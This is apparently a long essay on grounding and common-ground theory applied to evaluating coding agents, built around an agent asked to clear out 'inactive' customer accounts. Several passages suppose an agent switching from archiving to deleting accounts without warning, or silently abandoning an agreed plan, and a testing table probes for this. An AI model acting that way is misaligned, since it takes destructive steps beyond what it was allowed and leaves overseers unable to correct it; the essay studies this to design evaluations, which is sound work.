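More important for fan-out, neither condition required people to review code or merge changes. In the earlier illustration, leaving out review and reorientation raised the estimate from 2.3 agents to 5. The figures in the increase from 2.31 to 3.25 also count the most agents people had running at once, not how many they kept working acceptably. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes for each completed job, but described this check as lightweight.

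There is little other evidence from developers. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial of three research agents running at once, in which working in parallel increased the burden of oversight. They also cite a report by Cursor, which sells a coding agent, that parallel agents can double the number of code changes a developer submits each week. Submitted changes measure output, and Cursor has an interest in the result. A better test of fan-out would follow Olsen and Wood in giving developers more agents than they can use. It would also require developers to review the work, and it would count how many agents produce changes that pass an independent check.

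## Common ground and how people establish it

A developer who watches an agent closely can still let it archive the wrong customers if the two mean different things by "inactive". Something is common ground only if both parties know or assume it and each takes it to be shared.

Suppose the developer and the shop's support manager have each read an old note that defines an inactive account as one with no login for a year. Neither knows that the other has read it, so the definition isn't common ground even though they both know it. When the manager asks how many inactive accounts there are, the developer can't tell whether the manager means accounts with no recent logins or accounts with no recent purchases. If they had read the note together, the manager could say "inactive" without explaining it.

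### The regress of mutual knowledge

In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall use an example to show why it is hard to say how much each person must know about the other's knowledge. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing tonight.

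If only Ann has read the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. If Bob has read it too, and Ann knows this, he may still misunderstand her question, because he may not know that she has read it and will assume she means the old film. In another version, Ann marks the correction in pencil and secretly watches Bob notice her mark. She now knows that Bob knows she has read the correction. But Bob doesn't realise she saw him, so he may conclude that she expects him to think of the old film. However many layers of knowledge Ann checks, Clark and Marshall can construct a case in which the next layer is missing and Bob may still think of the wrong film.

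The philosopher Stephen Schiffer defined mutual knowledge of a fact as A knowing it, B knowing it, A knowing that B knows it, B knowing that A knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis had already relied on the same idea in 1969 to explain conventions. For example, if two people have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place, each should go where they expect the other to go, which depends on where the other expects them to go. Robert Stalnaker brought the idea into the study of conversation in 1978, using "common ground" for what speakers take for granted as shared.

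An endless list would take forever to check, yet Ann needs only a few seconds to ask her question. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally manage this by checking only the first few layers. They suggest that people easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth layer. They also cite a study in which no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe even a simple case of two people thinking about each other's thoughts, although much younger children often use phrases like "the dog" correctly.

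### Inferring common ground from a basis

Clark and Marshall's preferred answer, adapted from Lewis, is that people look for one good piece of evidence, called a basis, instead of checking layers. A fact *p* is common ground if there is a basis *b* such that:

1. each party has reason to believe that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each party that they all have reason to believe that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each party that *p*.

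Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the candle and the other person looking at it. The scene is the basis, and the fact is that there is a candle. Ann sees the candle and assumes that Bob is attentive and rational, which implies that he knows about it too. She also assumes that he reasons about her as she does about him, which implies that he knows that she knows. Ann could continue this series indefinitely, but she doesn't need to. Lewis calls it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", in a passage quoted in *Common ground*, a chapter of Clark's *Using Language* (1996).

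People find a basis mainly in shared communities, earlier conversation and shared surroundings.

| Basis | What each party has to assume | For the inactive accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Both belong to it, both know this, and everyone in it knows the fact | Programmers know that deleting a row differs from marking it as archived |
| Conversation | Both followed what someone said | The developer defined "inactive" earlier in the session, and the agent restated the definition |
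| Surroundings | Both are attending to the same thing at the same time | The developer and a colleague look at the list of selected accounts together |

People have to assume more when the evidence for their common ground is weaker. Clark describes looking at a shell on a beach with his son. Their joint gaze is excellent evidence that both know the shell is there, but poor evidence that both know how old it is. Similarly, a chat transcript is good evidence that the developer wrote "inactive" but poor evidence of what the developer meant by it.

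Clark also distinguishes inside information, the particular things that members of a community know, from outside information, a non-member's idea of the kinds of things they know. He can assume that an ophthalmologist knows about eye diseases even though he knows little about them himself. The local context that a coding agent lacks is inside information. The agent may expect the shop's staff to have a definition of "inactive" but not have the definition itself. A developer can easily forget that the agent lacks this information because it is fluent in English and code.

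### How people ground what they say

In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue that people need positive evidence that a sentence has been understood before it enters common ground. Many theories of conversation assume that saying it is enough, or at least if nobody objects. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recorded examples, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, and answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The first man succeeds in asking his question only once the other has understood it. If the reply had been a monthly salary, the two would have had to clear up the misunderstanding.

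Grounding is the process by which parties establish that something has been understood well enough. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers words for the listener to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood them, possibly after questions and corrections. Clark and Brennan describe four states the listener may be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing properly, hearing correctly without understanding, and understanding what the speaker meant. Typed text reaches an agent intact, so the most likely failure is that the agent misinterprets it.

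Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | In conversation | From the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker | It keeps working on the request |
| Relevant next turn | The listener answers the question | It asks which database to use |
| Acknowledgement | "Uh huh", or a nod | "Sure, I'll take care of it" |
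| Demonstration | The listener paraphrases | "I'll delete accounts with no purchase for a year" |
| Display | The listener repeats the words exactly | "Clear out the inactive customer accounts" |

The order suits some problems better than others. Exact repetition is ideal for a telephone number, and callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number they were given more than 70% of the time. But an agent that repeats "inactive" shows only that it received the word. A paraphrase is better evidence for this request because it exposes the misunderstanding at once.

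If every acknowledgement, such as "uh huh", needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation could move on. Clark and Schaefer propose that the evidence of understanding can be weaker at each step, and that a relevant next turn can end the process by starting a new contribution. Traum suggests instead that a response that only refers back to an earlier one needs no acknowledgement. On either account, an evaluator should look for evidence that the agent understood the request, but needn't expect every confirmation to be confirmed in turn.

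Acceptance often includes a repair, a correction of something misspoken, misheard or misunderstood. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) discusses an example in which one person says they are staying until Monday, and the other checks whether that means a week from tomorrow. The question takes seconds and keeps the two from planning around different Mondays. Speakers usually prefer to correct themselves, which takes fewer turns than waiting for the listener to object.

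### How much understanding is enough

The grounding criterion is the degree of mutual understanding that is enough for the current purpose. A rough idea of "inactive" may be enough if the developer wants to know whether the shop has hundreds or thousands of such accounts, but not if the developer wants to delete them. The two parties may also apply different criteria. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching his five-year-old to use a machine and keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied. In the shop example, an agent that is ready to delete accounts based on one ambiguous word is applying a much looser criterion than the developer would want.

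People in a conversation also try to limit the total work they do together to reach understanding. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers often say something imperfect and let the listener help. They may be short of time, or may not know enough about the listener to choose the right words. For example, "clear out the inactive customer accounts" is a sensible way to start if the listener will ask, "No logins, or no orders?", but a bad instruction if the listener will guess.

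Speakers can also split a request into instalments and wait after each one for evidence that the listener has understood. In another recorded example, someone explaining how to assemble a pump identifies a small spout and waits for an "okay" before saying where to put it. A developer does the same by having the agent select the accounts before telling it to archive them. An agent that receives the whole request at once could still establish which accounts the developer means before deciding what to do with them.

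### Grounding with an agent while the person is away

Clark and Brennan identify eight features of a medium that affect grounding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them. The parties share a physical space, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as the other produces them, can send and receive at the same time, and keep their turns in order. Email has only the other two, which let the parties reread messages and revise them before sending.

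Text chat with an agent falls between these while the developer is at the keyboard. Replies arrive quickly and in order, and both parties can reread earlier messages. When the developer leaves, the chat becomes much more like email, except that the agent may keep changing the database instead of waiting for a reply.

Losing a feature makes some ways of grounding more expensive. Clark and Brennan describe eleven costs, which affect the absent developer as follows:

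| Cost | In the example |
|---|---|
| Formulating and producing a message | The developer has to think of a definition and type it, while the agent can write a long plan in seconds |
| Receiving and understanding it | The developer has to read the plan after working on something else |
| Starting an exchange | The agent first has to get the developer's attention |
| Delay | One question may hold up the job for two hours |
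| Poor timing | A late "yes" may appear to answer a newer question |
| Changing speakers | Each reply takes so long that both parties put more into one message |
| Displaying things | The agent can't point at an account, so it has to supply a list or a link |
| Making a mistake | The agent may act on a wrong reading before anyone responds |
| Repairing it | The correction may arrive after the agent has archived 900 accounts |

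The first two rows are badly unbalanced. In conversation, long explanations tire the speaker as well as the listener. An agent can produce a forty-line plan with almost no effort, but the developer has to spend time reading it. The principle of least collaborative effort would favour a short message that puts the definition of "inactive" first, even if the agent has to do much more work to produce it.

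Settling the meaning early also takes less effort. In the first minute after the request, the developer still remembers it and can answer in a few words. Asking the same question an hour later means interrupting the developer, reminding them of the context and possibly repairing a misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan note that people revise emails before sending them because they can't easily rely on the recipient to fix a misunderstanding. A developer who is about to leave has the same reason to spend longer on the request.

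### Agreeing on names for strange figures

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account with eight pairs of Stanford students. The students in each pair sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen with identical sets of twelve cards, which showed abstract silhouettes from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. One student, the director, had cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. All six rounds took about 25 minutes.

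The director used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. The director's turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". In the simplest exchange, the director described a figure once and the matcher accepted it. Pairs placed 18% of figures this way on the first trial and 84% on the last. The shorter exchanges were still accurate, since the overall error rate was only 2%.

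Alternatively, people may say only enough to distinguish a figure from the others still on the table. Descriptions got shorter within each trial as fewer cards remained. But they shrank by 4.6 words per position on the first trial and only 0.4 on the sixth and last, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs had come to rely on agreed descriptions. Part of the difference arises because the eight-word descriptions on the last trial had less room to shrink. However, if the decline was linear, descriptions still shortened by about 76% from the first position to the last on the first trial, compared with 43% on the sixth, so their conclusion holds up fairly well.

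The directors might also have found shorter descriptions through practice alone. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return. This supports the idea that the pairs worked together, but not necessarily that they kept track of mutual knowledge. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a methodological paper, argues that an experiment on common ground must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. In the tangram task, however, the students gained information and made it common at the same time.

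The students also learned after each trial which cards they had misplaced, whereas a developer may not discover for weeks that an agent has archived the wrong customers. A phrase like "the usual clean-up" could therefore become routine while each party means something different by it. The phrase also depends on earlier sessions, so an agent that starts a new session without any record of them is like a new matcher who has never heard of the ice skater.

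### Seeing the work and talking about it

The tangram players could hear but not see each other, so their results don't show how much seeing the work would have helped. Clark and Krych (2004) had one person instruct another in building Lego models. Some instructors could talk with the builder and see the workspace, some could only talk, and others recorded their instructions in advance. When instructors could talk but not see the workspace, the main effect was that pairs worked much more slowly. Pairs made many more mistakes when the instructions were recorded, because the builder couldn't reply.

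In *The Use of Visual Information in Shared Visual Spaces* (2002), Robert Kraut, Darren Gergle and Susan Fussell studied how a shared view affects pairs working together. A helper who knew the finished design of a puzzle told a worker how to assemble it. The pairs could always talk, but the researchers varied whether the helper could see the worker's area and whether the picture was delayed. Pairs worked faster with a shared view, though the delay reduced the benefit. The view helped most when the puzzle was visually complex or the pieces had no simple names.

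In *Action as Language in a Shared Visual Space* (2004), Gergle, Kraut and Fussell found that pairs with a shared view were less likely to confirm their actions in words. When the worker put a piece in place, the helper could see whether the worker had understood, so neither needed to confirm it aloud.

A worker who misunderstands an instruction can pick the puzzle piece up again. But if an agent shows how it understood "clear out" by deleting 2,400 accounts, the user finds out too late to correct it. In a preview, a list of the accounts with their last logins and last purchases may work better than a description, because 2,400 customers, like puzzle pieces without simple names, are hard to describe in words.

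A shared display can also lead people to assume wrongly that they are looking at the same thing. In *Common ground in electronically mediated communication*, Monk describes an architect and a client discussing a plan that is too large for their screens. The client scrolls to a bedroom and refers to something "up there on the left", not realising that the architect is still looking at another part of the plan. An agent can make a similar mistake by proceeding as though the developer has read every line of its activity log.

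### The unread definition

Suppose the agent writes a forty-line plan before changing anything. Line 23 defines inactive accounts as those with no purchase for a year. The developer, who uses "inactive" to refer to logins, scrolls past the definition and clicks "approve". The definition might seem to be common ground, because it appeared on the developer's screen and the developer approved the plan containing it.

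It fails the third condition of Lewis's test. The obvious basis is the displayed plan together with the click. Both parties have reason to believe that the agent displayed the plan and the developer approved it, so the approval itself is common ground. But the basis does not indicate to the developer that "inactive" refers to purchases, because the developer hasn't read that line.

The agent still has some reason to treat the definition as settled. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that someone who lets a conversation continue signals that they believe they have understood, even if they are mistaken or pretending, and the developer's click sends the same signal. The result is like another of Clark's examples, in which Clark assumes that he and his son both think a shell is a snail shell, while his son assumes they both think it is a conch. Each believes they have common ground until Clark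 mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks what he means.

The developer accepted the plan as a whole without knowing that it included this definition. The developer may well deserve some blame, since people are bound by contracts they haven't read, but that doesn't show that the developer understood the definition. Stalnaker's later work bases common ground on what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which they need not believe. This makes the case for counting the definition as common ground a little stronger, but the developer still didn't knowingly accept it.

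A developer who had read line 23 and agreed with it would have clicked the same button, so the click doesn't show whether this developer did. Scrolling or time spent on the page would show, at best, that the developer might have read the line. A paraphrase from the developer would be much better evidence. The agent could also ask about a customer who logged in yesterday but last bought something fourteen months ago. If the developer says to keep the account, the two definitions conflict.

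An example customer can reveal the disagreement only if the two definitions classify that customer differently. In the earlier illustration, these customers are the 1,300 accounts with logins but no purchases and the 400 with purchases but no logins. Both definitions select the 1,100 accounts with neither, so a developer could approve any number of those without revealing the disagreement.

An evaluator can interview the developer afterwards to find out whether they understood the definition, but common ground also requires that each party had evidence at the time that the other understood it. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but the evaluator can check the log for the definition the model used in its queries and for any reply that gave it reason to treat that definition as agreed. If the only such reply was a click approving a forty-line plan, the grounding was too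 weak for a permanent deletion, even if the developer had read line 23.

### Does the theory fit long shared work?

Most of this evidence comes from short conversations with a clear goal. In *Awareness and teamwork in computer-supported collaborations*, Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2006) argue that knowledge in common is too static an idea for long, open-ended work. They give the example of a town committee designing a park. Its members have different expertise, change their plans as they go, and may have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Giving them all the same knowledge would be inefficient, and groups already tend to discuss what everyone knows instead of sharing what only some members know.

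They mainly criticize the theory of shared mental models, which describes the knowledge that team members have in common. They keep common ground as one of four things such a team needs, and describe it as a continuing process of testing and signalling shared beliefs. The other three are tacit ways of working that people learn by working together, goodwill from earlier cooperation, and the development of people's skills over time.

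Clark's theory allows for different expertise, because the parties need only enough mutual understanding for the current purpose. The developer doesn't have to know how the agent divides the accounts into batches, but both need to know who can answer which question. If only the billing manager knows which customers renew automatically, knowing that is more useful to the developer and the agent than guessing the answer.

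A different criticism comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through computers. Critics there object that common ground is too much about what is in people's heads, neglects their surroundings, and cannot be observed. Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg describe these objections in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* and reply that people coordinate through explicit agreements, conventions, precedents and obvious features of the situation. An observer can see at least the agreements and the features of the situation. This only partly meets the objection about observation, because an evaluator can see in a session log what evidence the parties exchanged but must still infer whether they understood each other.

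Nova and colleagues support their reply with a field study in which ten groups of three students hunted for a virtual object on a university campus, each using a tablet with a shared map. Afterwards, the students watched a replay and explained how they had known what their partners were doing. They most often mentioned the plan they had made in the three minutes before the game, followed by messages on the map. Most messages announced something, such as a player's position or sensor reading, and few were part of a dialogue. This is encouraging for a developer who agrees on a plan with an agent and then receives short status reports.

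But the game lasted at most half an hour, and its goal never changed. A real clean-up might take three months. In that time, the finance team could ask to keep every account with an unpaid invoice, the developer could move to another project, and a new agent session could start from an old instruction file. Nova and colleagues mention a "basic compact", an often tacit agreement to keep coordinating, but they don't test whether people maintain it over months. Clark's theory explains how the developer and the agent could agree on a definition of "inactive" in the first week, but it is much less useful for noticing in the tenth week that the definition is out of date.

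## Joint activity and the demands on a team member

Clark developed his theory mainly from conversation, but a database clean-up involves a lot of work that nobody talks about. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the theory to such work. They also looked at relay races, driving in traffic and coaching high school football, because conversation is a poor model for some kinds of coordination. Casual conversation doesn't require the split-second timing of a relay race or the directions a football coach gives players.

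In joint activity, each party's actions depend on the other's and both intend to coordinate. Two researchers who write half a paper each and join the halves at the end are only working in parallel. In the clean-up, the developer and the agent clearly depend on each other. It is harder to say whether an agent can intend to coordinate, and critics of calling agents teammates emphasize this doubt.

### The basic compact

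Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity depends on a basic compact, a usually unspoken commitment to support coordination and to signal when one can no longer do so. The compact also commits participants to put the shared work ahead of some of their own immediate goals and to repair common ground when they notice that it has failed.

They illustrate it with a convoy. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he plans to follow Alice, who has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated short cuts. Suppose a friend arranges this and Bob isn't sure that Alice has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If Alice and Bob had agreed directly, each would have been obliged to signal the other before leaving.

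The compact lets members leave if they warn the others. A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the rules of the road, but turns on the hazard lights to alert other drivers. An agent might find that archiving keeps failing and that only deletion would finish the job. Dropping the archiving plan could be sensible, but the agent would break the compact if it did so without telling the developer first.

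Two further requirements concern the work itself. Interpredictability means that the parties can predict each other's actions, including how long they will take, well enough to plan their own. Shared routines help the parties interpret silence. If an agent always reports after every 100 accounts, a missing report suggests trouble, but silence from an agent that reports irregularly is hard to interpret. Directability means that each party can deliberately change what the other is doing as conditions change. A stop button is a crude form of directability. An agent is more directable if it can act on a new instruction halfway through the job, such as "keep anyone with an unpaid invoice".

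### The missing handouts

In one case that Klein and colleagues describe, Gary gave a talk in Scotland on decision making, and someone in the audience asked him to repeat it in Vienna. He had another engagement, so his colleague Dave agreed to go. Dave had no time to prepare a talk, and Gary assured him he could use the one from Scotland. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to give Dave the presentation, and she did.

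The day before the trip, Gary found Dave under pressure because he still had material to put together. As they went through the slides, Gary asked where the exercise was, but Dave knew nothing about an exercise. By "presentation", Gary had meant everything he used in Scotland, including the handouts, but Veronica had taken it to mean the slide file.

Clark describes communication as a ladder with four rungs: attending to a message, perceiving its contents, understanding it and acting on it. Veronica received the request, read it and acted on it, but communication failed at the third rung, understanding. The failure stayed hidden because Dave, who didn't have the handouts and didn't know that he should, never asked for them, and Gary took the lack of questions as a sign that Dave had everything. Klein and colleagues call this pattern the fundamental common ground breakdown.

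They consider it fairly safe to infer the lower levels from a higher one, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it. But Veronica's action showed only that she had understood the request in some way. Similarly, a report of "2,400 inactive accounts cleared" doesn't show which meaning of "inactive" the agent used.

Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back would have worked. Veronica would probably have mentioned the missing text file only if she had wondered about it, and then she would simply have asked. An agent, however, can follow a standing rule to state its definition every time, even when nothing seems doubtful. Klein and colleagues' preferred remedy was for Gary to explain that he wanted Dave to run the same session in Vienna. The developer could likewise explain the purpose: "We pay for every live account, so archive people who have stopped visiting the site."

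### Ten demands on an agent

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turns this analysis into requirements for machines and offers them as a blueprint for design and evaluation. The requirements fall into five groups, shown here with their original numbers.

| What the agent has to do | Challenges | For the inactive accounts |
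|---|---|---|
| Keep to the compact | Enter into a basic compact (1) | Warn the developer before giving up on archiving |
| Be easy to follow | Be predictable (3); reveal status and intentions (5) | Show the selection rule and the next command |
| Follow the person | Model others' intentions and actions (2); interpret their signals (6) | Notice that "good, they never log in anyway" doesn't fit a selection by purchases |
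| Accept changes | Be directable (4); negotiate goals (7); plan collaboratively (8) | Work out with the developer what to do when finance wants some accounts kept |
| Use people's time carefully | Help manage attention (9); control the cost of coordination (10) | Raise the 1,300 accounts with recent logins in one short message |

A simulator study by Sarter and Woods, retold by Klein and colleagues, shows what can happen when a machine fails at both the second and fourth groups. Pilots had programmed their approach to a runway, including altitude limits at various points. Air traffic control then moved them to the parallel runway. When a pilot entered the new runway, the flight computer accepted it and deleted all the altitude limits, although they still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never realised what had happened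 and 12 realised too late to keep within the limits.

A human co-pilot would have known that the limits still applied. The flight computer followed a fixed rule, so we can learn little from the study about how often a language model would make this mistake. But an agent that receives a new instruction late in a long session could also stop following an earlier one, such as "don't delete anything", and a developer who sees it accept the new instruction has no reason to suspect this.

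An evaluator can't just add up scores on the ten demands, because some of them conflict. An agent that adapts to the developer's habits becomes harder to predict. One that reveals everything it does uses up the developer's attention, which it is supposed to protect. An agent with a fixed threshold for raising problems tends to speak too early or too late. The list also comes from incidents and earlier research, and Klein, Woods and colleagues did not test whether a system that met more of the demands would get better results.

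### Who can do each subtask, and who can help

*How to make automated systems team players*, by Christoffersen and Woods (2002), had already singled out observability and directability as what a machine needs to be a team player. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability and built a design method around all three. Each requirement runs in both directions:

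- **Observability:** each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible, and can read the other's signals.
- **Predictability:** each party acts in ways the other can rely on, and takes the other's likely actions into account.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, and can be influenced in turn.

Too much information can be as harmful as too little. Johnson and colleagues work out how much is enough by starting from the ways the parties depend on each other, which critics of levels of automation said the levels leave out. Dependence is hard when one party can't do the job without the other, and soft when help would make the work faster or more reliable.

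The designer breaks the job into subtasks and uses colours to rate each party, once as the performer and once as a supporter. For a performer, green means able to do the subtask, yellow means less than fully reliable, orange means able to do only part of it, and red means unable. For a supporter, orange means that the performer can't manage without the help, yellow that the help improves reliability, green that it improves efficiency, and red that no help is possible. An illustrative table for the clean-up might look like this:

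| Subtask | Agent performs | Developer supports | Developer performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define "inactive" | Orange: can list meanings but not tell which one the developer wants | Orange: has to choose | Yellow: knows the purpose but may forget customers on automatic renewal | Yellow: can find customers who don't fit the definition well |
| Select the accounts | Yellow: may mishandle accounts with no recorded login | Yellow: can check doubtful accounts | Green: can write the query | Green: can draft it faster |
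| Archive them | Green: can run the command | Red: can't make it run any better | Green: can run the command | Green: can prepare the command |

The orange cells in the first row show that the agent can't settle the definition alone. If the designer wants the agent to lead on this subtask, the developer has to see the possible meanings (observability), trust the agent to wait for an answer before selecting anything (predictability), and determine the query through that answer (directability).

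The colours in the last row suggest that the agent could archive the accounts without help, but they would be the same if it were deleting them. Johnson and colleagues recognise that permissions also make parties depend on each other, but the colours record only ability, so the designer has to note separately who must approve what. The ratings also depend on what the person assigning them has noticed. A developer who missed the ambiguity in "inactive" would have given the agent a green in the first row.

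Johnson and colleagues used the method in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. Johnson and colleagues' team placed first of 26, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. The win is weak evidence for the method because the teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked.

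Their account of one failed design is more convincing, because the team, robot and task stayed the same across versions. They recorded a script for grasping and lifting the hose so that the robot could repeat it automatically. The robot could not check its grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so, so the script kept failing. A second version paused after each step, which let the operator see a bad grip, but the only remedy was to abandon the script and make another. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In five contest runs, the team used 50 scripts. Half needed no intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed. An agent that shows its selection but offers only "approve" or "cancel" resembles the second version.

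### Teammates or tools

The argument for judging agents as teammates has four premises:

1. The result depends on what both the person and the agent do.
2. If it depends on both, it also depends on how well they coordinate.
3. The agent's behaviour makes coordination easier or harder.
4. An evaluation of an agent should cover whatever it does that affects the result.

An evaluation should therefore cover how the agent coordinates, as it would for a human team member. The first premise is true of the inactive accounts but not of a nightly script that runs without human involvement. The pilots' results support the second and third, since the pilots were experienced and the flight computer worked as designed, yet 16 of the 18 missed their limits or noticed the problem too late to keep to them. Christoffersen and Woods add that many systems work adequately only because resourceful people make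 up for uncommunicative machines. An agent may therefore get credit for the developer's effort when the joint result is good. The fourth premise is hard to reject.

This conclusion concerns what to measure and doesn't establish that an agent is a teammate. Zou and colleagues go further. They want agents to act as "active teammates" and progress in AI to be judged by how well systems work with people. The way people respond to machines gives some support for such language. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested whether people readily form team relationships with computers by telling some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other.

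Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who favours treating computers as tools, calls it a fallacy to infer from people's social responses that designers should make robots social. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book on human-centred AI, points out that a design that doesn't resemble a person might work better. For the clean-up, a table of accounts that the developer can sort by last login may be more useful than a friendly conversation about them. Shneiderman also quotes Nass's own later judgement, written with Victoria Groom, that "robots fail as teammates." Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them.

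A deeper objection is that an agent cannot make a commitment the way a colleague can. People rely on a colleague's promise partly because the colleague has something to lose by breaking it and can be held to account. An agent can write "I'll check with you before deleting anything", but nobody can hold it responsible if it then deletes the accounts. Calling it a teammate may also encourage people to blame it for failures that are the fault of the developer or the company that sold it. William Clancey, whose objection Klein and colleagues discuss, reserves collaboration for parties with projects of their own and would call such systems assistants. Klein and colleagues largely accept the difference. They say that no automation existing or foreseeable in 2004 could enter fully into a basic compact, but they keep the word "teamwork" because it helps designers avoid unpleasant surprises.

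An evaluator doesn't have to decide what kind of thing the agent is. A developer can rely on an agent that has consistently given warning before changing a plan, whatever is going on inside it. Drivers likewise rely on brake lights, which can't make commitments, because they come on whenever the car ahead brakes.

This reply answers the objection about reliance but not about responsibility, which stays with people however well the agent behaves. It is also limited, because a test gives direct evidence only about the behaviour it covers, whereas a conscientious colleague tries to keep the spirit of an agreement in situations nobody foresaw. The objection is therefore a good reason to vary the tests, but not to leave coordination out of them.

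### Testing the behaviour

Each test below uses a copy of the database and a plan to archive 1,500 accounts without deleting any.

| Behaviour | What the evaluator does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a change of plan | Makes archiving fail, so that only deletion would finish the job | A warning before the first step outside the plan |
| Says when it can't continue | Withdraws database access after 900 accounts | A report that 900 are done and 600 are not |
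| Is predictable | Pauses the run and asks the developer what the agent will do next | The share of answers that match the log |
| Takes direction | Says halfway through to keep customers with unpaid invoices | How many such customers it still archives, and whether it still avoids deletion |
| Directs attention well | Adds a few accounts that logged in after the agent made its selection | Whether it raises these accounts without reporting every routine batch |

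The first test needs control runs in which archiving works. Otherwise, an agent that announces a possible change of plan every few minutes would always pass, even though the developer would soon stop reading its messages. The warning also has to leave the developer time to respond.

A few successful runs are weak evidence, because an agent that silently abandons the plan in 10% of such situations still has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 of them without doing so. The evaluator should also vary the cause of the failure, since an agent may handle a full disk properly but a missing permission badly.

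The compact also applies to the developer. If the developer leaves for a two-hour meeting without saying so, the agent may plan its work expecting a quick answer. If finance has asked to keep some accounts and the developer forgets to tell the agent, it will archive the wrong customers even if it passes every test in the table. The evaluator should therefore check when the developer learned of each change and when they told the agent.

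## Measuring common ground between people and language models

Researchers have inferred common ground from three kinds of evidence in what the parties say and do. They count grounding acts, such as clarifying, acknowledging and repairing. They check whether the parties converge on shared expressions, as the tangram players did with "the ice skater". They also set tasks that the parties can hardly complete without understanding each other.

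| Evidence | For the inactive accounts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding acts | The agent asks what "inactive" means, or replies "Got it" | An agent can acknowledge a request it has misread, and an absence of questions can mean good understanding or a careless guess |
| Shared expressions | Both parties write "inactive accounts" throughout | The same words can have different meanings, and different words the same meaning |
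| Success on a joint task | The agent archives the right 1,500 accounts | The agent may have guessed correctly, or the developer may have corrected every visible mistake |

### Grounding acts in chat logs

A 2024 study by Shaikh and others found that language models produced few grounding acts. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) then counted these acts in real conversations, sorting them into three groups. Advancing acts build on what the parties already understand, and include acknowledgements and follow-up questions. Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty by asking for clarification or by "overresponding" (supplying more than the user asked for). In addressing acts, the user responds to a failure by correcting the other party (a repair), rewording the request (a reformulation) or starting a new session.

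The conversations came from WildChat and Bing Chat, in which people used OpenAI's models, and from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well.

Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and models did so in 2% of theirs. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models. The models overresponded in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

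The first two comparisons are between users and models, which have different roles in a conversation. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. But their users made repairs or reformulations in about 7% of turns, while users of the models did so in about 23%. This comparison is rough because the datasets contain different tasks, but it suggests that a low rate of clarifying questions is not a fault in itself, and that an evaluator should check whether the questions come where the request is unclear.

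Failures also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the probability of an addressing act was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the previous turn had contained one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, but the same pattern could arise without one failure causing the next if some conversations involve harder requests. Suppose a quarter of conversations have a 36% chance of failure at every turn and the rest have a 4% chance. The overall rate is 12%. Three-quarters of the failures occur in the difficult conversations, so the chance of another failure right after one is 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 4 = 28%. An early repair is therefore a useful warning about the rest of a job, but it isn't clear from the logs whether preventing the first failure would prevent later ones.

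The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to forecast from the opening message how the user would continue, and kept messages for which its forecast was confident and correct. Depending on the message, a tested model earns credit for asking a follow-up question, asking for clarification, or doing neither. For example, the message "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification.

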